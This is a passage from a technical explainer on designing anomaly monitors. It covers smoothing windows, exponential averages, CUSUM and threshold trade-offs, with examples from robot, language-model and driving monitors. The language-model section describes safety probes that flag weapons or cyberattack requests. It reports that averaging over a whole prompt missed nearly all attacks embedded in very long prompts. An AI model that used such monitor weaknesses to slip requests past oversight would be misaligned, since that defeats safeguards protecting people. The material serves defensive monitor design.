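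A long window detects faint problems much sooner. With $\delta = 0.5$, a monitor that uses single scores would take 208 steps on average to raise an alarm, or about 21 seconds, while the 40-step average has an even chance of raising one within four seconds. But a long window delays the alarm when the problem is severe. With $\delta = 2$, the 100-step average takes 16 steps to cross the threshold, compared with 4 steps for the 4-step average. No single length suits every failure, and an engineer without failure labels doesn't know which $\delta$ to expect.

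One way to cover all three rises is to run several windows at once and divide the permitted false alarms among them. If three windows may each raise a false alarm on one step in 3,000, together they do so on at most one step in 1,000. Each window then needs $z = 3.40$, which modestly increases the minimum lengths for the three rises, from 3, 10 and 38 steps to about 3, 12 and 46.

Brief problems set an upper limit on the window. If trouble lasts only $b$ steps, a window longer than $b$ also contains normal scores, and its expected average peaks at $b\delta/w$. Measured in standard deviations of the average, the peak is

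$$\frac{b\,\delta}{\sqrt{w}},$$

which shrinks as the window grows. Take a burst of five steps, half a second, with $\delta = 2$. While the whole burst is inside the window, the chance of an alarm at any one step is 92% for a 5-step window, 53% for 10 steps, 7% for 40 steps and 2% for 100 steps. The 40-step window that the faint problem needs would probably miss this one.

### Correlated scores and overlapping windows

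The square-root rule assumes independent scores. If neighbouring scores have a correlation of $\rho$, scores two steps apart a correlation of $\rho^2$ and so on, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{1}{w}\left[1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{w-1}\left(1-\frac{k}{w}\right)\rho^k\right].$$

With $\rho = 0.9$, which is plausible for camera frames a tenth of a second apart, the average of ten scores has a standard deviation of 0.85, compared with 0.32 if the scores were independent. Averaging these ten scores reduces noise about as much as averaging 1.4 independent scores would.

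An engineer who overlooked this correlation and used the table's threshold of 0.98 would get false alarms on 12.6% of steps instead of 0.1%. Keeping the rate at 0.1% would take a threshold of 2.64, and after a rise of 1 the monitor would then raise an alarm on 2.8% of steps, hardly better than the 1.8% without smoothing. The minimum window for that rise grows from 10 steps to about 170, or 17 seconds. It is safer to set the threshold from averages computed on recordings of normal operation, because these already include any correlation between scores.

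Smoothing also makes successive values correlated. Two successive 10-step averages share nine of their ten scores, so if one is above the threshold the next probably is too, and false alarms come in runs. Even if the scores are independent and 0.1% of steps raise an alarm whatever the window length, a new run begins about every 1,000 steps without smoothing, every 1,800 steps with a 10-step window and every 3,400 steps with a 40-step window.

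The longer window would therefore be less disruptive for someone who has to respond to each new alarm, if both windows had the same false-alarm rate per step. If they had the same rate per run, the longer window could use a slightly lower threshold and detect more. Several alarms in a row from a long window also only weakly confirm one another, because they come from almost the same scores.

### Exponentially weighted averages

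Many monitors use an average that gives the most weight to the newest score and gradually less to older ones. If $A_t$ is the average after score $S_t$ arrives, then

$$A_t = \lambda S_t + (1-\lambda)A_{t-1}, \qquad 0 < \lambda \le 1.$$

A score from $i$ steps ago has weight $\lambda(1-\lambda)^i$. The monitor stores only one number, whereas a sliding window needs the last $w$ scores.

The weight $\lambda$ does the job of the window length. As course notes from Montana State University explain, the average behaves like a monitor of single scores when $\lambda$ is near 1 and like a cumulative sum when it is near 0. For independent scores with a standard deviation of 1, the exponential average settles at a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\lambda/(2-\lambda)}$. Setting that equal to $1/\sqrt{w}$ gives the matching weight:

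$$\lambda = \frac{2}{w+1}$$

Quality-control textbooks and articles recommend weights between about 0.05 and 0.3 for an exponentially weighted moving average, which correspond to simple moving-average windows of 39 down to 6 steps. The software company SAS states in its documentation that the two kinds of average have similar properties, and that their long-run control limits are the same when the weight matches the window.

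They respond to a change at different speeds, though. After a rise of $\delta$, the expected exponential average reaches the threshold after

$$k = \frac{\ln\!\left(1-\dfrac{z}{\delta\sqrt{w}}\right)}{\ln(1-\lambda)}$$

steps. For a rise of 1 and a matching window of 40, that is about 13 steps, compared with 20 for the plain average. With a matching window of 100, it is 18 steps compared with 31. But at 10 steps, the shortest window that works for this rise, the exponential average needs 19 steps and the plain one 10, because some weight always remains on old normal scores. An engineer who doesn't know how large a rise to expect has less to lose from a long exponential average than from a long plain one.

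### Sums over 1 to 50 steps in robot policies

The most detailed test of window length on learned systems comes from Römer and colleagues, who built a robot monitor called FIPER. The policies it monitors plan a short sequence of movements, carry out the first part, then observe the scene again and make a new plan. FIPER counts each new plan as one step and computes two scores for it.

One score measures how unfamiliar the observation is. It uses two neural networks, which both receive the policy's internal encoding of the camera images and other readings. One network has fixed random weights. The other learns to reproduce the first network's output on observations from successful runs. The score is the distance between the two outputs, which is small for familiar observations and typically larger for new ones.

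The other score measures how undecided the policy is. The policy generates between 30 and 256 alternative plans for the same observation. For each future moment in the plans, FIPER divides the space of planned positions into cells and computes the entropy

$$-\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the share of plans that fall in cell $c$. It then adds up the entropies over the length of the plan. A policy that can pass an obstacle on either side may produce plans that are far apart, so their variance is high even if both options are good. The plans still fall into a few cells, so their entropy stays fairly low.

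FIPER adds up each of its two scores over a separate sliding window and raises an alarm only when both sums exceed their thresholds. The researchers tested it on 1,500 simulated runs of three tasks and 40 real runs of two other tasks, folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair under a table.

To compare windows, they needed a measure that rewards both correct and early alarms. They defined *timestep-wise accuracy* as

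$$\text{TWA} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{P}\sum_{i}\left(1-\frac{t_i}{T}\right) + \frac{N_{\text{quiet}}}{N}\right),$$

where $P$ is the number of failed runs, $t_i$ is the time of the alarm in each failed run that the monitor caught, and $T$ is the maximum run length. $N$ is the number of successful runs, and $N_{\text{quiet}}$ is the number of those without an alarm. An alarm a quarter of the way through a failed run therefore earns 0.75 of a detection. A monitor that flags every run at the start scores 0.5, and so does one that never raises an alarm. A monitor that identifies every failure perfectly but only at the last moment also scores 0.5.

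TWA weighs late alarms against false alarms at a fixed rate. For a monitor that catches every failure, delaying all its alarms by a tenth of the maximum run length lowers TWA as much as raising false alarms in another tenth of successful runs. Römer and colleagues note that the right balance depends on the job. In surgery an early warning may be worth extra false alarms, while in a warehouse a misplaced object may do little harm and each false alarm takes up someone's time. The window with the highest TWA is therefore best only for an operator who weighs delays and false alarms in roughly the same way as TWA does.

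#### Against a single step

Xu and colleagues proposed raising an alarm based on the current score alone. In FIPER's tests, this method flagged most of the successful runs as failures. Adding up the scores over a sliding window greatly reduced the false alarms and delayed detection only slightly.

Less noise probably explains only part of that improvement. The researchers applied the threshold to each step separately, with nominal false-alarm rates of 1–10%. Runs of the simulated sorting task last 47 steps on average. If the scores were independent, a 5% false-alarm rate per step would flag 91% of successful runs of that length. Sums over a window change slowly from step to step, so a run has fewer separate chances of a false alarm, as in the clustering calculation above.

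The results for FIPER's observation score on its own fit this explanation. Römer and colleagues found that the score worked best with a window of one step when they set a constant threshold from the highest score in each successful run. This threshold already accounts for the many chances of a false alarm in a run, so smoothing had fewer false alarms left to prevent.

#### Against the whole history

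An earlier monitor, STAC, measures how much each new plan disagrees with the last one and adds up these scores from the start of the run. In FIPER's comparison, adding up the whole history sometimes improved accuracy but made detection much slower. This approach did best on tasks where failed runs lasted much longer than successful ones.

If scores average 1 and every successful run ends within 50 steps, the sum of a successful run's scores rarely goes far above 50. A failed run that continues to step 75 will pass that level soon after step 50, even if none of its scores was unusual. The monitor is then largely measuring how long the run has lasted. It can separate failed runs from successful ones quite accurately, but it gives little warning.

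A sliding window sums the whole history of scores when the run is shorter than the window. The longest run was 38 steps in the task of pushing a T-shaped block and 22 steps in the chair task, so a 50-step window never dropped a score in either. The 50-step results for those tasks therefore don't show the effect of dropping old scores.

#### Between 1 and 50 steps

When Römer and colleagues varied the window from 1 to 50 steps, longer windows generally improved accuracy but usually delayed detection. The best length differed widely between monitors. For each monitor, the table gives the window with the highest TWA, with results averaged over the five tasks. Detection time is a fraction of the maximum run length and covers only failures the monitor caught.

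| Score | Best window | Failures detected | False alarms per successful run | Detection time | TWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from clusters of past observations | 40 | 99% | 76% | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| Unlikeliness of observations (Xu and colleagues) | 15 | 55% | 16% | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Unfamiliarity of actions | 2 | 43% | 20% | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Disagreement between successive plans (STAC) | 15 | 52% | 17% | 0.42 | 0.57 |
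| FIPER, observations only | 1 | 89% | 55% | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| FIPER, actions only | 45 | 92% | 44% | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| FIPER, both | 25 and 50 | 92% | 35% | 0.30 | 0.65 |

The rows differ in threshold type as well as window length, because the researchers used the outcomes of the test runs to choose the best of both for each score. A team without failure labels could set FIPER's thresholds from successful runs alone, but it would have no similar way to choose the window length.

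Even FIPER, which had the best result, flagged 35% of successful runs, many of which took place in deliberately altered conditions. That would be far too many false alarms for a robot that abandons its attempt at every alarm.

On the pretzel task, which detector did better depended on the measure. The action score alone, with its best window of 45 steps, had a TWA of 0.75, compared with 0.68 for the full monitor, because it raised its alarms much earlier, at 0.13 of the maximum run length instead of 0.33. The full monitor had higher accuracy when timing was ignored, at 85% compared with 82%.

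### Averages over tokens in language models

A language model processes and generates text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A monitor can score each token with an *activation probe*, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already produced those activations. For this kind of monitor, window length is measured in tokens, and a run is one prompt or one exchange with a user.

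*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that Anthropic developed to stop its Claude models from giving out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe produces a score after every token, and one score above the threshold flags the exchange. Without smoothing, a single odd token could block a harmless answer. During training, the researchers therefore averaged the scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens. After training, they switched to an exponential average because it stores only one number between tokens. By the formula above, the weight that matches 16 tokens is about 0.12.

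Training also gave more weight to the parts of an exchange where the average score was highest. An exchange labelled harmful may begin with a long harmless stretch, which the probe should not learn to flag. Training with either the smoothing or the weighting alone let fewer harmful answers through than training with neither, and using both worked best.

Cunningham and colleagues set each probe's threshold so that the probe refused 0.1% of exchanges in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The improvement therefore did not come from accepting more false alarms. They compared smoothing with no smoothing but did not test different window lengths, so the experiment supports averaging over tokens without showing that 16 is the right length.

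In the complete system, the probe selects which exchanges a larger, more compute-intensive classifier examines. The final score for those exchanges is a weighted average of the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe's. During a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges, and fewer than one in a hundred of those were flagged. The system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges, including any correct flags, so false alarms affected at most that share of traffic. When a harmless exchange crosses the probe's threshold, the second check uses some computing time but doesn't by itself interrupt the user, so the threshold can be much lower than if the probe worked alone.

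*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) shows what can happen when the window is far too long. The team trained probes for Gemini models to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. They used mostly short prompts for training, then tested the probes on long ones in which a request came before, after or among large amounts of ordinary computer code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

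The researchers compared four probes that combine token scores in different ways. Two average over the whole prompt, one with equal weights and the other, an attention probe, with learned weights. The other two compute a short average at every position and use the highest as the prompt's score. One uses an exponential average with a weight of 0.5, which reduces noise about as much as a 3-token window, and the other uses learned weights within a 10-token window.

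| Average | Short harmless prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole prompt, equal weights | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Exponential, about 3 tokens | 1.0% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% |
| Whole prompt, learned weights | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| 10-token window, learned weights | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |

The four probes missed similar shares of attacks in short prompts, but averaging over the whole prompt missed nearly all attacks in long ones. A 1,000-token request makes up about 0.1% of a 900,000-token prompt, so it barely changes an equally weighted average. This is the short-burst problem from the worked monitor on a much larger scale. Learned weights trained on short prompts still missed 88% of attacks in long prompts, although such weights could in principle pick out the few tokens that matter.

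The exponential average instead raises false alarms, especially on long prompts. It flagged about 1% of short harmless prompts but 110 of the 812 long ones (13.5%). The probe takes the highest average in the prompt, and a long prompt can have hundreds of thousands of them, which gives random peaks more chances to cross the threshold. The long prompts also contained different material, so length may not explain the whole increase. With the exponential average, the probe also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about computer security, compared with 8% with the equally weighted whole-prompt average.

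The probe with the 10-token window had a false alarm rate of 0.7% on short prompts and only 1.2% on long ones. It also has a more capable scoring network than the exponential probe, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of lengthening the window from 3 tokens to 10. The two probes with learned weights make a closer comparison. Replacing the whole-prompt average with 10-token windows cut missed long attacks from 88% to 3%, but flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts.

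A different threshold could not have fixed the whole-prompt average. Kramár and colleagues chose each threshold to minimise a weighted sum of errors on separate, labelled short prompts. False alarms had a weight of 50 on ordinary prompts and 2 on harmless security questions, while missed attacks had a weight of 5. When they reduced the weight on missed attacks to 1, which favours higher thresholds, the exponential average flagged 4.2% of long harmless prompts instead of 13.6%, and missed 4.8% of long attacks instead of 1.7%. The equally weighted whole-prompt average missed every long attack.

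### A report of stable results from 40 to 120 steps

Window length mattered a great deal in these experiments. But *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* (Shukla, 2025) reports that the performance of a monitor of AI agents "remained stable" for windows of 40 to 120 steps. The paper gives no figures for this comparison.

The window in Shukla's monitor has a different function. The monitor tracks about 15 measurements, such as response time, cost, toxic output and user feedback. It converts each measurement $m$ into

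$$\frac{m-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over the last $w$ steps, with a default of 80. The window therefore sets the baseline for comparison, like a calibration stretch that moves along with the system. It does not smooth the score.

Changing the length of such a baseline has little effect on how visible sudden problems are at first. Five steps after a jump, 88% of it is still visible against a 40-step mean and 96% against a 120-step mean. The length matters more for slow or lasting problems. After 40 steps, the shorter baseline has absorbed the jump completely, while two thirds of it is still visible against the longer one. A steady drift that is slow enough to be small compared with the noise stands out about three times as much against a 120-step baseline as against a 40-step one.

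The monitor's exponential averages would hide much of that difference. Shukla combines the measurements into five scores, including one for safety and one for cost, and raises an alarm when a score moves too far from its own exponential average. With the default weight of 0.25, only a tenth of the original gap between a score and its average remains eight steps after a sustained jump, whichever baseline the monitor uses. A second test, which looks for unusual combinations of the five scores, could still respond after that.

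The experiment was also too small to reveal moderate differences. Shukla ran each simulation ten times, and the mean delay in detecting an agent that drifted from its goal was 5.6 seconds, with a standard error of 0.9. If two window lengths had similar standard errors and separate runs, their mean delays would have to differ by about 2.5 seconds, or 45% of the average, to be distinguishable from noise. The range of 40 to 120 also leaves out short windows, where the worked monitor and FIPER's tests show some of the largest effects.

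Another reason for caution is that the reported delays are inconsistent. The paper reports that the monitor detected problems 2.3–3.9 seconds sooner than fixed thresholds did across all types of anomaly, but its averages for goal drift are 5.6 and 12.3 seconds, a difference of 6.7. The claim of stability is therefore weak evidence even about baselines, and no evidence about smoothing windows.

An older experiment had a better chance of finding an effect because it varied how long the anomalies lasted. Schwenk and Bach (2014), in *Detecting Behavioral and Structural Anomalies in MediaCloud Applications*, monitored the software components of a video-conferencing service once a second. They used windows of 20 to 160 seconds and gave the detector all the measurements in each window at once, without averaging them.

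When normal behaviour was steady, the detector caught 86% of short artificial anomalies with a 20-second window and all of them with a 60-second window. It needed a 100-second window to catch all the longer anomalies. When normal activity rose and fell, it needed 100 seconds to catch all the short anomalies and 160 seconds to catch all the long ones. The false alarm rate stayed below 1% throughout.

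Longer windows did not dilute the short anomalies here, because the detector received every measurement separately instead of their average, but they did add delay. Schwenk and Bach therefore recommend the longest practical window for an administrator investigating a system, and a shorter one when alarms must be immediate, even though it will miss some of the longer anomalies.

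## Early alarms against false alarms

A higher threshold or a longer window reduces false alarms but usually delays true ones. Statisticians have studied this trade-off since the 1950s, and for simple cases they know the shortest delay that any monitor can achieve at a given rate of false alarms. Whether that delay is short enough depends on how quickly a problem in the monitored system leads to failure.

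### Delay and lead time

Detection delay and lead time add up to the time between the start of trouble and the failure, so a longer delay leaves less time to respond. An alarm prevents a failure only if the lead time is at least as long as the response takes. If a failure comes six seconds after trouble starts and the response takes four, the monitor has two seconds to raise the alarm.

Sometimes even a very short delay is too long. NeuroNCAP, a simulator that puts driving networks into dangerous situations, includes a simple safeguard that brakes when the network detects an object in the car's path. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites results in which a car with this safeguard hit stationary obstacles in 9.6% of runs. When another road user approached from the front at speed, the car crashed in every run.

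For example, suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres a second and an alarm sounds half a second after an obstacle appears 60 metres ahead. Braking at NeuroNCAP's maximum of 6 m/s², the car needs about 20 metres to stop, so it stops with more than 30 metres to spare if the obstacle is a parked car. If the obstacle is a car coming the other way at the same speed, the two are only 45 metres apart when the alarm sounds, and they collide about 1.8 seconds later. Even without the delay, the oncoming car would still hit the first.

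Xiong and colleagues built a learned monitor, RiskMonitor, that estimates whether the driving network's planned path will bring the car within a metre of another road user in the next three seconds. One version, RiskMonitor-T, uses the network's internal representations of the plan and of nearby road users. The other, RiskMonitor-G, also uses the road users' predicted positions relative to the plan. When either version raised an alarm, the simulated car braked to a stop.

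| Scenario | Collisions without a monitor | With RiskMonitor-T | With RiskMonitor-G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary obstacle | 36.6% | 6.0% | 0.6% |
| Road user from the side | 70.0% | 30.0% | 14.8% |
| Road user from the front | 85.2% | 43.6% | 55.6% |

RiskMonitor-G prevented nearly all collisions with stationary obstacles but only about a third of frontal collisions. The researchers chose each threshold to maximise the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, both calculated per frame. An alarm counts the same under that measure whether or not the car still has time to stop.

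### Average run length

In normal operation, the average run length is the mean number of steps to a false alarm. After a change, it is the mean detection delay, assuming the change persists until the alarm.

At ten scores a second, one false alarm an hour corresponds to an average normal run length of 36,000 steps. If false alarms come at random, the monitor has a 10% chance of raising one in the first six minutes and a 63% chance of raising one in the first hour.

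For a threshold on single, independent scores, each run length is one divided by the probability of an alarm per step. With the worked monitor's threshold at 3.09, the normal run length is 1,000 steps and the mean delay is 55 steps. Raising the threshold to 4 increases the normal run length to about 32,000 steps, but also increases the mean delay to 740 steps, or 74 seconds.

*Learning Unknown Interdependencies for Decentralized Root Cause Analysis in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Mohanty, Ramanan and Gebraeel, 2026) reports a similarly steep rise in detection delay. Its monitor is designed to find the source of a fault in a plant whose processes affect one another. The anomaly score measures how far a process model's prediction errors are from their usual pattern, and the threshold is a percentile of the scores in normal operation. When Mohanty and colleagues raised the threshold from the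 75th to the 97.5th percentile in a simulation, the delay grew, in their words, exponentially. In the worked monitor, the same change would raise the mean delay from 1.6 to 5.9 steps.

The direction of this result is credible, but the reported delays are hard to interpret. With the threshold at the 95th percentile, the mean time to a false alarm was 27.8 and the mean time to a true alarm was 112.4. A monitor that ignored its input would have equal times, so this one apparently responded more slowly to faults than to normal data. Each simulated fault lasted ten steps, so if the times are also in steps, the average true alarm came long after the first fault had ended.

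Mohanty and colleagues also tested the monitor on an industrial test plant under cyberattack, where the threshold hardly affected the delay. Raising the threshold from the 95th to the 99.5th percentile changed the mean delay from 52.5 to 48.5 minutes. This could happen if the scores stayed low for most of an hour and then jumped far above both thresholds.

The false-alarm results from the plant are contradictory. According to the paper's text, the time to a false alarm rose with the threshold for every model, but in the table it falls from 131 to 71 minutes for the main method. A higher threshold can't be crossed sooner on the same recording. The average could fall if recordings with no alarm were left out, but there is no mention of this in the paper. The test also covered only one day of attacks, so it is weak evidence that a stricter threshold doesn't delay detection.

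### The cumulative sum

A monitor can reduce the delay by combining evidence from several scores. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, does this without a fixed window. If $S_t$ is the latest score, the sum is

$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + S_t - k),$$

and the monitor raises an alarm when $C_t$ exceeds $h$.

At each step, the monitor subtracts an allowance $k$ from the new score and adds the result to the running sum. In normal operation the scores average zero, so the allowance pulls the sum down. If the sum would fall below zero, the monitor resets it to zero. Without this reset, a long period of normal operation would leave a large negative sum, which later high scores would have to cancel before the monitor could raise an alarm.

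A textbook chapter, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, applies this rule to 15 random numbers. The first seven come from a normal distribution with mean 50 and standard deviation 5. From the eighth on, the mean is about 1.3 standard deviations higher. The table uses $k=0.5$ and $h=5$ and shows the first 12 numbers, converted to standard deviations from 50.

| Step | Score | Score − $k$ | Sum |
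|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.96 | −2.46 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.24 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 2.14 | 1.64 | 2.13 |
| 5 | −0.95 | −1.45 | 0.67 |
| 6 | −0.03 | −0.53 | 0.14 |
| 7 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| 8 (change) | 1.95 | 1.45 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 1.89 | 1.39 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 1.86 | 1.36 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 1.14 | 0.64 | 4.98 |
| 12 | 1.43 | 0.93 | 5.91 (alarm) |

The alarm comes on the fifth score after the change. No threshold on single scores could have caught this change without a false alarm, because the highest of the 15 scores, the fourth overall, came before the change.

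The sum also gives a rough estimate of when the change began, which is just after the sum was last zero. Here the estimate is step 2, six steps too early, because the sum never quite returned to zero before the change.

A CUSUM in effect checks every window length at once. It raises an alarm if, for any $w$, the average of the last $w$ scores exceeds

$$k + \frac{h}{w}.$$

With $k=0.5$ and $h=5$, an alarm requires a mean score of 1.5 over the last five scores, 1.0 over the last ten or 0.625 over the last 40. The same settings therefore help detect both brief problems and faint ones, which needed different sliding windows. A five-step burst that raises the mean score by 2 has at least an 87% chance of triggering an alarm before it ends. A lasting rise of 0.5 takes 38 steps on average to detect, compared with 208 steps for a threshold on single scores with a similar average time between false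 alarms.

The chapter also compares the average run lengths of a CUSUM and a single-score threshold of 3 standard deviations. Both are two-sided, so they respond to unusually low scores as well as high ones.

| Change in mean | Single score | CUSUM, $k=0.5$, $h=5$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

The CUSUM has fewer false alarms than the single-score threshold and detects small changes much sooner. The threshold is slightly faster for changes of three standard deviations or more, so engineers often run both.

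Most anomaly scores need only a one-sided chart, since a low score is no cause for alarm. In standard tables, a one-sided CUSUM with the same settings has a normal run length of 931 steps, twice the two-sided figure. The delay for a rise of 1 is the same in both cases, at 10.4 steps. An engineer who used the two-sided table for a one-sided monitor would therefore expect twice as many false alarms as would occur.

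Because a fault may remain after an alarm and a repair, the monitor can restart its sum at $h/2$ instead of zero. In the two-sided example, this cuts the mean delay for a change of 1 from 10.4 to 6.35 steps, while the normal run length falls only from 465 to 430.

### The shortest possible delay

The best achievable delay depends on how much evidence each score provides. If trouble raises the mean of a standard normal score by $\delta$, the logarithm of how much more likely a score $x$ is after the change than before it is

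$$\ln\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)} = \delta x - \frac{\delta^2}{2},$$

where $f_0$ and $f_1$ are the probability densities before and after the change. After the change, this averages $I=\delta^2/2$ per step, the information per step. In the worked monitor $\delta$ is 1, so each score contributes $x-0.5$, exactly what a CUSUM with $k=0.5$ adds to its sum.

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, studied monitors that must have a normal run length of at least $\gamma$. For each monitor he took the mean delay in the worst case, over every time when the change might occur and every sequence of scores that might precede it. As $\gamma$ grows, the smallest worst-case delay that any monitor can achieve approaches

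$$\frac{\ln\gamma}{I}$$

in relative terms, and the CUSUM reaches this limit. In 1986 George Moustakides proved a stronger result: for independent scores with known distributions before and after the change, the CUSUM has the smallest worst-case delay at every normal run length, not only at very long ones.

The next table applies this to the example monitor. The CUSUM figures come from a standard approximation that agrees with published tables to within about 1%.

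| Normal run length | Time at ten scores a second | Mean delay, single score | Mean delay, CUSUM | $\ln\gamma / I$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | 100 seconds | 55 steps | 10.5 steps | 13.8 steps |
| 10,000 steps | 17 minutes | 305 steps | 15.0 steps | 18.4 steps |
| 1,000,000 steps | 28 hours | 11,500 steps | 24.2 steps | 27.6 steps |

The CUSUM's delays are shorter than $\ln\gamma/I$ because the formula gives only the leading term. The difference stays at about 3.4 steps, so it matters less as the normal run length grows.

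Cutting the CUSUM's false alarms to a tenth delays detection by only 4.6 more steps, or about half a second. In normal operation the sum tends to fall, so the chance that random variation raises it to $h$ shrinks exponentially as $h$ increases. Once an anomaly starts, the sum rises by 0.5 per step on average, so the delay grows only in proportion to $h$.

This added delay depends heavily on the size of the change. The same tenfold reduction in false alarms adds 18.4 steps for a rise of 0.5 and 1.2 steps for a rise of 2. Correlation between neighbouring scores also increases the delay. At a correlation of 0.9, the information per step falls to a nineteenth, so for a normal run length of 1,000 steps the leading term of the delay grows from 13.8 to 262 steps, or 26 seconds. No choice of threshold or window can avoid that delay if the only sign of trouble is a lasting rise of 1 in such scores.

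Other definitions of the best delay lead to different rules. Pollak, in *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution*, minimises the mean delay among cases with no earlier false alarm, without assuming the worst possible scores before the change. Polunchenko, Sokolov and Du (2013), in *Quickest Change-Point Detection*, review four versions of the problem, some of which treat the time of the change as random. All four assume known distributions before and after the change.

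### Unknown changes and uncertain baselines

For a learned system without failure labels, neither distribution is fully known. A CUSUM needs an expected size of change to set $k$. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends half the rise that the engineer most wants to detect, which gives the shortest delay for that rise at a given normal run length. The one-sided tables show the cost of guessing wrong:

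| $k$ | $h$ | Normal run length | Delay, rise of 0.25 | Rise of 0.5 | Rise of 1 | Rise of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 8 | 737 | 84 | 28.8 | 11.4 | 5.2 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 931 | 142 | 38.0 | 10.4 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 716 | 206 | 68.2 | 13.4 | 3.3 |

A CUSUM designed for small changes, with a low $k$, detects large changes only a step or two later than one designed for them. At ten scores a second, that delay is only 0.1 or 0.2 seconds. A CUSUM designed for large changes can be very slow to detect small ones, so a low $k$ is the safer choice when an engineer doesn't know how large the change will be. Some sequential tests don't require an assumed size.

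Mistakes about normal behaviour can be more damaging. If the true normal mean is 0.25 higher than the engineer assumed, normal operation registers as a rise of 0.25. With $k=0.5$ and $h=5$, the monitor then raises a false alarm every 142 steps instead of every 931.

Even a baseline averaged from 100 independent normal scores has a standard error of 0.1. If the estimate is too low by that much, the normal run length falls from 931 to about 415 steps. An engineer who wants rarer false alarms needs a more precise baseline, because the same error has a larger proportional effect on a stricter CUSUM. It reduces a nominal run length of 1,000,000 steps to about 110,000.

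The spread of the scores may also change with their mean. *Nearly Optimal Change-Point Detection with an Application to Cybersecurity* (Polunchenko, Tartakovsky and Mukhopadhyay, 2012) analyses a model in which the variance is proportional to the mean. A CUSUM that adds up only differences in the mean doesn't use the evidence in the changing spread, so the optimality result doesn't apply to it.

Mei (2006), in *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution*, fixes the detection delay for a given change and minimises false alarms, rather than fixing the false-alarm rate and minimising the delay. This suits systems with a firm deadline, such as a car that needs a certain distance to stop. It also means the engineer doesn't have to promise a false-alarm rate for normal behaviour that can't be specified exactly.

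### False alarms per minute of driving

Xiong and colleagues also tested RiskMonitor outside the simulator, on 150 recordings of real driving, each about 20 seconds long. Four driving networks planned a path every half-second, but the recorded car did not follow those plans. A "collision episode" is therefore a stretch in which the plan would have brought the car within a metre of another road user, not an actual crash.

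The researchers counted neighbouring alarms as one event. An alarm was false if no collision episode occurred during it or in the next three seconds. An episode counted as detected if an alarm came between three seconds before its start and its end. For RiskMonitor-G, the better of the two versions on these recordings, the results across the four networks were:

| False alarms per minute | One every | Collision episodes detected |
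|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 120 seconds | 33.6–54.0% |
| 1 | 60 seconds | 45.5–68.8% |
| 2 | 30 seconds | 70.9–83.9% |

Even with a false alarm every two minutes, the monitor missed about half or more of the episodes. The estimates are also imprecise. The lowest, 33.6%, has a 95% confidence interval of 24–43%.

A simpler monitor checks whether the network's predictions overlap its planned path. It was competitive up to about one false alarm a minute, but beyond that its detections levelled off. It scores every frame without a predicted overlap zero, so a lower threshold can't pick out the more dangerous of those frames.

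One false alarm an hour would be far more tolerable, but the recordings total only 50 minutes. A monitor with that rate would have a 43% chance of raising no false alarms in that time. Even if a monitor raised none, the 95% upper limit on its rate would be 3.6 an hour, assuming that false alarms occur independently. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one an hour takes at least three hours of driving without a false alarm, and measuring the rate to within about 20% takes around 100 hours. The threshold must be chosen on separate data, because a threshold chosen to avoid the false alarms in one recording will tend to look better on that recording than on new ones.

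### Choosing the threshold by cost

The run-length tables show which combinations of delay and false alarms are possible. To choose among them, an operator has to compare the costs of delay and false alarms. The statistical software company SAS lists this "economic design" as one of three ways to set up a CUSUM, alongside choosing target run lengths or error probabilities.

With $f$ false alarms and $\nu$ failures an hour, the expected cost per hour is

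$$f\,C_{\text{stop}} + \nu\left(m\,C_{\text{miss}} + l\,C_{\text{late}}\right),$$

where $m$ is the share of failures without an alarm and $l$ is the share with an alarm that comes too late to prevent them. A late alarm may still limit the damage. In the head-on example, braking reduces the closing speed from 30 to about 19 metres a second. Late alarms can be common, too. In Wang and Zhou's driver-takeover study, more than a third of the alarms that counted as detections came less than a second ahead.

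Suppose that the worked monitor guards a system that fails once every ten hours, six seconds after trouble begins, and that the response takes two seconds. The monitor then has 40 steps to raise an alarm in time. If a late alarm costs half as much as a miss, the best of three single-score thresholds depends on how many needless stops would be as bad as one miss:

| Threshold | False alarms per hour | In time | Late | Missed | Cheapest if one miss equals |
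|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 360 | 98% | 2% | 0.3% | more than about 8,000 stops |
| 3.09 | 36 | 52% | 15% | 33% | about 660 to 8,000 stops |
| 4 | 1.1 | 5% | 3% | 92% | fewer than about 660 stops |

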